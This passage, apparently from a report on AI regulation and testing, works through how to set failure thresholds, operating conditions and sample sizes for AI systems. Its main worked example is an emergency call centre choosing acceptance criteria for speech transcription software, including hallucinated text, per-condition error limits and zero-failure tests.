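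The margin of error causes another difficulty. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution but needs large samples. For a margin m at 99% confidence, the number of pictures is

n = ln(100)/(2m²).

If δ is 1% and the estimated failure rate is 0.5%, the margin can be half a percentage point, which requires about 92,000 pictures. For a δ of one in a billion, the formula gives more than 2 × 10¹⁸ pictures. At a million pictures a second, the test would take about 73,000 years, so the method as described could not certify Levy and Perl's own example, though they acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative.

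The test also starts only from pictures that the system already classifies correctly, so a detector that misses 10% of pedestrians in clear pictures could still get a certificate. The authority would need to set a separate minimum for performance on clear pictures.

To cover several conditions, Levy and Perl weight the failure rate in each by its share of driving, as in the delivery company's estimate, and require the total to be no more than δ. Their braking example has three conditions but no measured results, so the figures below are invented, with a δ of 1%.

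| Condition | Share of driving | Highest failure rate allowed | Share of the budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sensor noise | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| Glare | 5% | 6% | 0.3 points |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 20% | 0.2 points |

This system may miss one pedestrian in five through a scratched lens. The average doesn't show that this risk is concentrated in the one car in a hundred that always drives with a scratched lens. The budget therefore also needs a minimum level of performance for each condition.

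Despite these problems, the certificate has an important advantage over Article 15's "appropriate" level because anyone with access to the system's confidence scores can repeat the test with the same δ and ε, and a bad result refutes the certificate. The test is practical if δ is 1% or 5% instead of one in a billion.

### From a safety target to a model requirement

Levy and Perl state their limit per hour of driving, but their test measures the failure rate per picture. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to convert one into the other, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms the sign if its model detects it in at least six.

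The derivation starts with the severity of the harm. Aviation guidance allows failures with minor effects up to once per 1,000 flight hours, and a faulty warning counts as minor because the pilots also watch for signs. A *fault tree*, a diagram of how component failures combine, then sets the limit for missed signs at 4 in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to 1 in 5,000 signs because an average flight encounters two.

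If the model misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the system fails when at least seven of the 12 images are misses. The probability of this is

P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.

| Images in which the model misses the sign | Signs the system misses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 2,000,000 |
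| 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 256 |
| 30% | 1 in 26 |

The model just meets the target when it misses 12.4% of images, and Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. Missing one image in ten is good enough here because the model gets 12 chances. Pai calculates that testers need at least 26,393 independent images to check the rate to within 1.2 percentage points, half of that margin.

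Pai also argues that abnormal inputs belong inside the operating envelope, so that failures on them count towards the same limit. This would close a loophole in the ISO draft, which separates disturbances inside the intended domain from inputs outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany, a poor microphone is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. The distinction is reasonable, but a provider could use it to declare phone photographs outside the domain of its CV reader, even though applicants will send them.

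Pai leaves the calculation for abnormal inputs to future work, but an example shows why it matters. Suppose 5% of approaches to a sign happen in fog.

| | Clear weather | Fog | All approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approaches | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Images in which the model misses the sign | 8% | 30% | 9.1% |
| Signs the system misses | 1 in 86,000 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 515 |

The model misses the sign in 9.1% of images on average, which meets the 10% requirement, but the system misses almost ten times as many signs as the target allows. When an aircraft approaches a sign in fog, all 12 images are foggy, so the model's misses are concentrated in the same approaches. To meet the target overall, the model can miss the sign in just under 20% of foggy images. That limit falls to less than 14% at an airport where half of all approaches are in fog, and to 12.4% if the system must meet the target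 in fog alone.

Even these limits assume that misses in the same fog are independent. Consecutive images look alike, so a model that misses the sign in one will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, it misses the sign in all 12 images or in none, and a miss rate of 10% per image means the system misses one sign in ten. Pai accepts that the images are not independent and uses the formula only to set requirements, not to verify them. Testers therefore also have to count how many signs the system misses over the whole approach to each sign. They also need a limit on false warnings, which Pai's calculation omits.

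### Australia's criteria for its own agencies

The Australian government's testing criteria for its agencies' AI systems specify the kinds of test in more detail than Article 15 does. Under *Statement 28*, agencies must test a system over an extended period, simulate edge cases, operate it "under extreme conditions" and test it with incorrect or harmful inputs. The statement does not define "extreme" or set a threshold.

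*Statement 26* requires agencies to define for themselves what counts as a pass. It suggests repeating tests, setting minimum values, and comparing the system with a reference, such as an earlier version or staff doing the work by hand. The comparison is a good way to find a suitable threshold for the task. If clerks correctly read 91% of photographed CVs, an agency can require the software to do at least as well on the same photographs. The agency should still check which photographs the software misreads, because it may fail on every one from a particular kind of phone, while clerks' mistakes are more likely to be scattered.

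Under Article 15, the provider, which has a product to sell, decides what is appropriate. An Australian agency sets its own threshold and has to use the system it accepts, so it has more reason to make the threshold demanding. But an agency that has already announced a new system may also prefer an easy test. The criteria require only "a degree of independence" between testers and developers, so the tester can come from inside the agency.

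### Fixed numbers or limits for each use

A regulator can enforce a fixed number much more easily than a word like "appropriate". NHTSA can test any new car in the same twelve pedestrian conditions, and a manufacturer whose car hits the dummy cannot argue that its performance was appropriate. Buyers can also compare products that were tested the same way.

That standard covers a single function, however, while Article 15 applies to AI systems used in exams, lending and surgery. No single δ could suit both a CV reader and a surgical robot. Even within aviation, the limit for catastrophic failures is a million times stricter than the limit for minor ones.

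A fixed δ also achieves little if the provider chooses ε. Suppose the law required software to read 95% of degraded CVs correctly. A provider could comply by testing slightly faded scans and leaving out phone photographs. Regulators would need detailed knowledge of every product to fix ε for each one, and they will overlook or leave out some conditions, as NHTSA did with rain.

Setting a separate limit for each use avoids these problems but is hard to enforce. If a provider sets its threshold at 80%, a regulator who thinks this is too low has to show that it is inappropriate for that product, which the provider knows far better. A competitor could set 95%, and both would claim to comply. Buyers might reward the stricter company, but only if both publish results from the same test.

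Aviation combines the two approaches. Public guidance sets the tolerated failure rate for each level of harm, and the manufacturer derives the model's limit for the particular use from that rate. The manufacturer still has some discretion, for example in classifying a failure as minor, but an inspector can challenge each step.

European standards could adopt the same division. They could set maximum failure rates for each severity of harm and prescribe a few test conditions for each type of product, such as CVs photographed at 50 lux. Providers would derive the remaining limits themselves and publish their results. The hardest part would be ranking harms such as an unfair rejection, because people disagree about how serious it is and applicants rarely find out that a misread CV was the cause.

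### Who would choose δ and ε

Only Levy and Perl use the symbols in this sense, but every approach needs someone to choose a threshold and the conditions in which it applies.

| Approach | Who chooses the threshold | Who chooses the conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 without standards | Provider | Provider | Provider's own tests and risk analysis |
| Tamponi and colleagues | Provider, guided by standards for the field | Provider, from a list for the field | Good practice and shared experience |
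| Levy and Perl | Public authority | Regulators and developers together | Public deliberation, foreseeable inputs |
| Pai | Regulators for the harm, manufacturer for the model | Manufacturer, in the operating envelope | Safety assessment |
| Australian criteria | Agency | Agency | Agency's requirements or a reference system |

Levy and Perl are right that choosing δ is a social question, not an engineering one. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for faster travel. Engineers can estimate how often a CV-screening system will wrongly reject someone, but that estimate does not settle what rate is acceptable, and applicants as well as employers should have a say in that. According to Levy and Perl, no major jurisdiction has yet begun to deliberate on this.

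The evidence used to set δ should include how much harm a failure does, how likely a person is to catch it, and how well the current process handles the same bad inputs. Aviation's limits are based on decades of experience, but Levy and Perl acknowledge that some new uses, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, have no comparable accident record. For those uses, an authority could base the first limit on how well people perform and tighten it as results come in.

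The evidence for ε is easier to collect, because an employer can sample last year's CVs, just as the delivery company could sample images from its vans. The developer should disclose the conditions in which it knows its model fails, but it should not have the final say, because it could use the same knowledge to leave some of them out.

An authority would need experts to do this for every kind of high-risk system, and a shortage of experts has already delayed the standards. The authority would do better to start with the few products that can do the most harm. In the meantime, the employer can write both numbers into the contract, for example by requiring the software to extract at least 95% of employment dates correctly from phone photographs taken at 50 lux or more.

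## Setting thresholds and sample sizes: a worked example for emergency-call transcription

Like Levy and Perl's public authority, an emergency call centre that buys transcription software has to choose a maximum failure rate and the conditions in which it applies. It also has to decide how many calls to test. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), already lists live transcription and translation among the uses of AI in such centres. Callers phone from roadsides and crowded stations, and some cannot speak.

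### Text that nobody spoke

Speech recognition software can write fluent sentences that nobody spoke, which researchers call *hallucinations*. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often OpenAI's Whisper did this on 13,140 short segments from recorded interviews. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others formed a control group. The researchers ran every segment through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, then checked those where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said.

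Whisper invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. In one, the speaker said only that a firefighter or some other rescuer might be coming, and Whisper added a worker "who sustained critical shock". Of the transcripts with invented text, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health problems, and 8% imitated a broadcaster or a website, for example by thanking people for watching. Altogether, 38% contained at least one of these harms.

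The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Pauses made up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the control group's, and segments with longer pauses were more likely to contain invented text. Emergency lines have to expect such speech because some callers are having a stroke, which can cause aphasia.

The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that appeared in both transcripts. In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced invented text. Koenecke and colleagues also reran 250 random segments and found one new invention. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%, so the sample was too small to show that the overall rate had fallen.

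### Newer systems

Koenecke and colleagues had selected the 187 segments because Whisper failed on them, so the segments give little evidence about where other systems fail. Five other companies' services invented nothing in them, and the researchers concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers, including three from Nvidia, on company earnings calls. All seven invented text, at rates from 21% to 44% of segments. The researchers chose segments on which the recognisers disagreed, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

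Recordings without speech are a harder test. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, two recent recognisers, each produced text for 25.2% of noise-only files. A model trained to recognise uncertain signals did so for 4.5%. General audio models have the same weakness. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed white noise as "She asked if I had seen the movie."

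Developers can reduce invented text, but some methods also remove real speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) compared OpenAI's models with two Malay versions trained partly on recordings without speech.

| Model | Wrote words for silence | Wrote words for other non-speech sounds | Word error rate on clear English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 89.9% | 3.5% |
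| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 59.5% | 80.7% | 3.5% |
| Malay version of large-v2 | 35.7% | 76.0% | 3.5% |
| Malay version of turbo | 16.7% | 9.3% | 10.6% |

The last model produces the least invented text, but it recovered only 41.1% of short phrases that a voice actually spoke, compared with 69.8% for the base model. Its error rate on real Malaysian speech was also nearly twice that of turbo, so its specialisation in Malay doesn't explain the poor recovery. Zolkepli then trained models on silence together with recordings of a voice speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best of them wrote words for only 2.4% of silent recordings and recovered 82.7% of real phrases, so a buyer can reasonably demand both. It still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

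Invented text can be very rare in transcripts of ordinary speech. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports that its own recogniser invented text in 0.002% of samples from Mandarin benchmarks. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found consistently low rates in parliamentary speech but rates of up to 20% in noisier telephone conversations.

### Why word error rate misses the problem

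Sellers usually report the *word error rate*. It adds the words that the system replaced (S), dropped (D) and inserted (I), and divides by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I)/N

Suppose a caller speaks 200 words, and the software's only error is to transcribe "he is not breathing" as "he is breathing". That transcript has a word error rate of just 0.5%, while one that leaves out ten "um"s does no harm but has a rate of 5%.

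*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) compares word error rate with the share of recordings for which a system invented text. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of about 19% on both US Supreme Court recordings and medical conversations, but it invented text in 15.4% of the court recordings and 4.5% of the medical conversations. The two measures can also rank systems differently. On one set of conversational speech, Whisper large-v3 had a lower word error rate than HuBERT, an older type of model (15.5% against 21.3%), but invented text more than three times as often (7.9% against 2.4%). A language model classified the transcripts and agreed with human judges somewhat less often than they agreed with each other, so small differences mean little.

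When nobody speaks, N is zero and the formula has no value, so testers tend to leave such recordings out. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) excluded the one clip in its check that contained no transcribable speech, and Barański and colleagues also discarded files without speech. Leaving out silence can hide many failures. Zolkepli found failures in 0.41% of clips from a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to the parts with speech, compared with 54.7% of clips from uncut YouTube recordings.

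The call centre should therefore count calls that contain a dangerous error, and include silent calls in the test.

### An imaginary call centre

The call centre in this example and all its figures are invented. The centre takes 200,000 calls a year and wants a live transcript for the call handler and the ambulance crew. The handler still listens to every call.

First, the centre ranks errors by what they could cause.

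| Class | Examples | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Wrong house number, a lost "not", an invented "yes" after "Is she breathing?" | Help goes to the wrong place, or the caller gets the wrong instructions |
| Moderate | Wrong caller's name, a repeated phrase that fills the screen | The handler loses time |
| Minor | A missing "um", a wrong tense | None |

General severity scales would misjudge some of these insertions. Barański and colleagues used a language model to rate the severity of each insertion, with a "minor" class for low-impact additions such as filler words. Six of their seven recognisers inserted the word "yes" when nobody had said it, which is harmless in an earnings call but could stop an emergency call handler from giving resuscitation instructions.

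The centre then chooses its conditions. To measure the effect of noise, *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* (Moser, Stanic and Sariyar, 2025) tested six recognisers on 99 German emergency dialogues, generated with synthetic voices and mixed with four kinds of noise at five levels. The table shows how much error rates rose compared with the quietest noise level, at which speech was 18 decibels (dB) stronger than the noise. At 0 dB, speech and noise are equally strong.

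| Speech relative to noise | Rise in word error rate | Rise in error rate for medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| 13 dB | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 8 dB | 1.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 3 dB | 6.2 points | 5.7 points |
| −2 dB | 19.6 points | 16.7 points |

Errors increase sharply below a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3 dB, so the centre treats calls below that level as a separate condition. The kind of noise also matters. Noise from a large crowded space such as a station caused the most errors, including "intravenous" transcribed as "intranasal", while chatter in a room had little effect, so a single "background noise" condition would mix easy and difficult calls.

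The centre also needs a condition for poor phone lines. When *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio in a set of recordings, a small Whisper model made 51,797 insertions, 86% of them repetition loops.

| Condition | Severity | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Speech at least 15 dB above noise | 90% |
| Traffic | 3 to 15 dB | 4% |
| Crowd | 3 to 15 dB | 2% |
| Loud noise of any kind | Below 3 dB | 1% |
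| Poor line | 10% to 30% of the caller's audio missing | 2% |
| Long pauses | Caller silent for more than 40% of the call, including silent lines | 1% |

A call that fits several conditions goes into the rarest of them.

### A limit from tolerable harm

A serious error in the transcript does harm only if the handler misses it and it affects the response. Let N now be the number of calls a year, c the share of serious errors that handlers catch, h the share of uncaught errors that delay help, and H the number of delays a year that the centre will tolerate. The highest acceptable share of calls with a serious error is

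p = H / (N × (1 − c) × h).

The centre traces 15 delays a year to its present handwritten notes and decides to tolerate at most 10 from the software. If handlers catch 95% of serious errors and a tenth of the rest delay help, the limit p is 10/(200,000 × 0.05 × 0.1), or 1%. If handlers catch only 80%, the limit drops to 0.25%. The centre therefore has to measure the catch rate c, for example by planting errors in the transcripts of practice calls. These calls should be noisy, because noise causes more software errors and makes it harder for handlers to catch them.

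### What human transcribers achieve

The centre also needs to measure how accurately people transcribe the same calls. It can't rely on a general published figure, because human error rates depend on the recordings and on how carefully people work. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) cites human error rates of 5.1% and 6.8% for two sets of telephone conversations, both lower than its own measurements on the same data.

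Recent recognisers can beat people at transcribing sentences in noise. In *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), 20 listeners got 95.1% of words right in clean recordings and 85.6% in noisy ones, while Nvidia's Parakeet got 95.0% right in noise. But the paper sets negative scores to zero before averaging, to keep a few catastrophic failures from distorting the results, and those are the failures that matter for an emergency line. On a larger set of recordings, Whisper's repetition loops produced scores as low as −2061%, or more than 21 errors for every word spoken.

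In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025) played licence plate numbers to people and speech recognisers over a simulated public-safety radio link with transmission errors. People were more accurate than every configuration of Whisper and Google's recogniser, especially when the errors came in long bursts. Those recognisers are older than Parakeet, which may explain part of the difference. A random plate number also gives no context for guessing a lost character, and neither does a house number. The centre should therefore compare people and software on addresses and other critical facts, not on all words.

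Two trained transcribers can work independently on the same calls, an approach the study of religious radio used for 100 of its clips. A third person settles disagreements using the incident record, which shows where the ambulance went. The transcribers may mark a passage as unclear, as listeners could in de Oliveira and colleagues' study.

Suppose the transcribers make serious errors in about 0.8% of calls in every condition. The 1% limit is then achievable and close to human performance. If they made serious errors in only 0.3% of calls, the centre should tighten the limit, since it could get better transcripts from people. The 0.8% baseline is uncertain too, because 8 errors in 1,000 calls are compatible with a true rate from about 0.35% to 1.6%.

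The centre can base its cap on abstention on the share of calls in which transcribers mark a passage unclear. If that share is 2% for quiet calls and 35% for calls with loud noise, the centre might allow the software 3% and 40%. The software must also mark each abstention. If it drops a sentence without marking the gap, as the quietest model in Zolkepli's test might, the omission counts as an error, and as a serious one if the sentence contained a critical fact.

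Calls on which the system abstains count toward the total, as ungradable photographs should in eye screening. How those calls are then handled also matters. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for sorting emergency calls, sends callers to a dispatcher with immediate priority if they sound distressed and the software cannot understand them.

### What a 2% average lets through

Suppose another centre sets a single limit of 2% on serious errors across all calls. The software makes serious errors in 0.5% of quiet calls, which are 90% of the total, and in 12% of noisy ones. The average is

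0.90 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 12% = 1.65%,

so it passes. With 200,000 calls a year, it would make serious errors in 900 of the 180,000 quiet calls and 2,400 of the 20,000 noisy ones. Someone calling from beside a motorway would be 24 times as likely to get a dangerous transcript as someone calling from a quiet kitchen.

The error rate in noisy calls could rise further, to 15.5%, before the average reached 2%. If the seller reduced errors in quiet calls to 0.1%, the rate in noisy calls could rise to 19.1%, so improving the software where it already works well would let it perform worse on noisy calls and still meet the same average.

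A per-condition floor prevents this. The first centre allows serious errors in at most 1% of calls in each of the six conditions. The overall rate then cannot exceed 1%, whatever the mix of calls, so the centre needs no separate limit on it.

### Why 299 calls

No test can prove that the error rate is below 1%, but a test can make it unlikely that a worse system passes. If a system makes a serious error in a share p of calls, and the calls are independent, the chance that n calls contain no serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The centre wants this chance to be at most 5% when p is at the limit. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

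n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

For p = 1%, this is 298.1, so the centre needs 299 calls without a serious error. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains that engineers use *zero-failure tests* like this one to demonstrate the reliability of equipment.

| Limit on serious errors | Calls needed, all without a serious error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
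| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of error-free calls needed to show that the error rate is probably below a given limit is roughly 3 divided by that limit. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that zero observed errors do not mean zero risk. A seller who reports no errors in 100 calls has shown only that the rate is probably below 3%.

"95% confidence" here means that a system with an error rate of 1% would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that a passing system has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how good the candidate systems are.

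The centre needs 299 calls for each condition. If it drew calls at random, it would need about 29,900 to get 299 with loud noise, so it should search its archive for each condition separately.

### Good systems that fail

A zero-failure test can reject good systems. A system with a true serious-error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of failing by making at least one serious error in 299 calls.

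| True error rate in every condition | Passes one test of 299 calls | Passes all six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 22% | About 0.01% |
| 1% | 5% | Almost never |

To have a 95% chance of passing all six tests, a system could make a serious error in no more than about one call in 35,000, although the centre asked for no more than one in 100. The centre would therefore reject many systems that meet its needs, and sellers who understood their chances of passing might not bid.

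The remedy is to use a larger sample and allow a few errors. In every row of the next table, a system with an error rate of 1% passes a single test at most 5% of the time.

| Serious errors allowed | Calls for each condition | Calls for all six | System with a 0.1% rate passes one test | Passes all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 1,794 | 74% | 17% |
| 1 | 473 | 2,838 | 92% | 60% |
| 2 | 628 | 3,768 | 97% | 85% |
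| 3 | 773 | 4,638 | 99% | 95% |

This differs from the five-of-seven rule that carmakers wanted for braking tests. That rule allowed failures, but its sample was too small to screen out bad systems.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) reaches almost the same numbers with a different method. It estimates the error rate with a margin d and passes the system if the estimate is below the limit minus d. The required sample is about z²p/d², where p is the expected error rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With a limit of 1%, an expected error rate of 0.5% and a margin of 0.5 points, the sample is 768 calls, and a system passes with up to three errors.

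If checking one call takes half an hour, the sample in the last row of the table takes about 2,300 hours to check and the sample in the first row about 900. The extra work is worthwhile when few sellers compete or a rejection would delay a useful system. If several sellers have error rates near 0.01%, most of them will pass the zero-failure test, which takes less work.

The centre has to choose a row before the test. Suppose it tests 299 calls, finds one serious error, and then adds 174 calls to try to meet the one-error rule. A system with a 1% error rate now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the centre instead runs the same test ten times, each time on new calls, that system has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

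### Six conditions at once

If the centre buys the system only when it passes all six tests, using six tests doesn't weaken the centre's protection. A system that is too unreliable in just one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that condition, and the other five tests can only lower its chance of being accepted.

This changes if the centre would accept the system for some conditions and not others. A system with a 1% error rate in all six conditions then has a 26% chance of passing at least one test (1 − 0.95⁶). The financial-document study suggests a *Bonferroni allocation*, which divides the permitted 5% equally among the tests. Each test gets 0.83% and needs 477 calls instead of 299 if no errors are allowed, or 1,026 instead of 773 if three are allowed.

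The centre wants the option of a partial pass, so it tests 1,026 calls for each condition and allows at most three serious errors in each set. A system with a true serious-error rate of 0.1% passes any one test 98% of the time and all six 88% of the time. The two rarest conditions each occur in about 2,000 calls a year, so the centre needs at least six months of recordings.

### Clips from one call

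Cutting long calls into short clips is a poor way to reach 1,026, because all the clips from one call share a speaker, a phone and a background. If the software transcribes a caller's accent poorly, it may fail on every clip from that call, so ten clips provide little more evidence than one.

A common approximation divides the number of clips by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of clips per call. The correlation ρ is 0 if errors in the same call are unrelated and 1 if all the clips in a call succeed or fail together. Suppose a seller reports no serious errors in 300 clips, ten from each of 30 calls.

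| Correlation within a call | Equivalent number of independent clips | Error rate that the test can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Adding different noises to the same recording creates the same problem. Moser and colleagues' 1,980 files come from only 99 dialogues, which they allowed for in their statistics. Each kind of noise at each level has only 99 recordings, which could at best rule out an error rate of 3% or more.

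Even separate calls can depend on each other. Twenty people may report the same motorway crash, with the same traffic noise in the background and the same place name that the software may misspell. The centre should therefore test only one call from each incident and each caller. If a call is in the test, the centre should also keep every call from that incident out of the seller's training data. Zolkepli similarly splits data by source recording, because a dozen segments can come from one call.

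### The completed criterion

The centre also has to fix the software's settings so that the test matches the product it will use. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) found that Whisper produced no text past the end of its recordings when the testers used options that OpenAI had added to prevent this. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program for running models in production, lacks several of Whisper's safeguards, so a test with them would be a poor guide to a product that runs without them. The centre should take the same care with noise-removal software, which made noisy recordings harder for both people and the newer recognisers to transcribe in de Oliveira and colleagues' experiment.

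| Part | Requirement for the imaginary call centre |
|---|---|
| System tested | The complete product, with the centre's phone system and the same version and settings as in daily use |
| Conditions | Quiet, traffic, crowd, loud noise, poor line and long pauses, at the severities stated above |
| Serious errors | At most 1% of calls in each condition |
| Evidence | 1,026 real calls for each condition, from separate incidents and callers, with at most three serious errors |
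| Moderate errors | At most 5% of test calls in each condition |
| Abstention | At most 3% of quiet calls, 8% with traffic, 15% with a crowd, 40% with loud noise, 20% on a poor line and 5% with long pauses |
| Response to unclear speech | A visible mark in the transcript within two seconds, and no invented text |
| Silent lines | No words; any that could pass for an answer count as a serious error |
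| Judging | Two call handlers who do not know which system wrote the transcript, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Attempts | Two at most, each with new calls |
| New test | After any change to the model, its settings or the phone system |

At these caps, the software could leave a passage unclear in about 4.2% of all calls, or 23 a day. The centre should check that its handlers can cope with that number, especially on New Year's Eve.

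Three errors within the allowance are still worth examining. If the software confused the same two street names each time, the seller can probably fix the fault, which would otherwise recur at the centre every week.

### After a partial pass

Suppose the software passes in four conditions but makes serious errors in 12% of calls with a crowd or loud noise. The contract should specify before the test what happens in this case, because afterward both sides will have a reason to argue for the result they want.

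The centre could narrow the operating envelope by switching off the transcript in those two conditions. Callers in a noisy station would then get the service they get today, provided the centre has not cut staff in the meantime. This works only if the software detects such calls. To bring serious errors down from 12% to 1%, it has to switch off in at least 92% of these calls. It also has to keep checking during each call, because a caller may walk out of a quiet house into traffic. If it also switches off in quiet calls, those count towards the cap on abstention. The centre should test the switch on new calls.

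Human review is the better choice if crews rely on the transcript in noisy places. A second person would listen to about 6,000 calls a year, or 16 a day, and would have to correct at least 11 of every 12 serious errors before anyone acted on them. That is realistic for invented sentences, which a listener can easily recognise as false, but much less so for a house number that nobody can hear. When a number is inaudible, the reviewer should ask the handler to have the caller repeat it.

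The centre should reject the system if it fails on quiet calls, because there would be little useful work left for it to do. The centre should also reject the system if serious errors are concentrated among people with impaired speech and the software cannot recognise when it is failing them. The centre cannot switch off the transcript for these callers in advance, and a person having a stroke may be unable to correct a wrong address.
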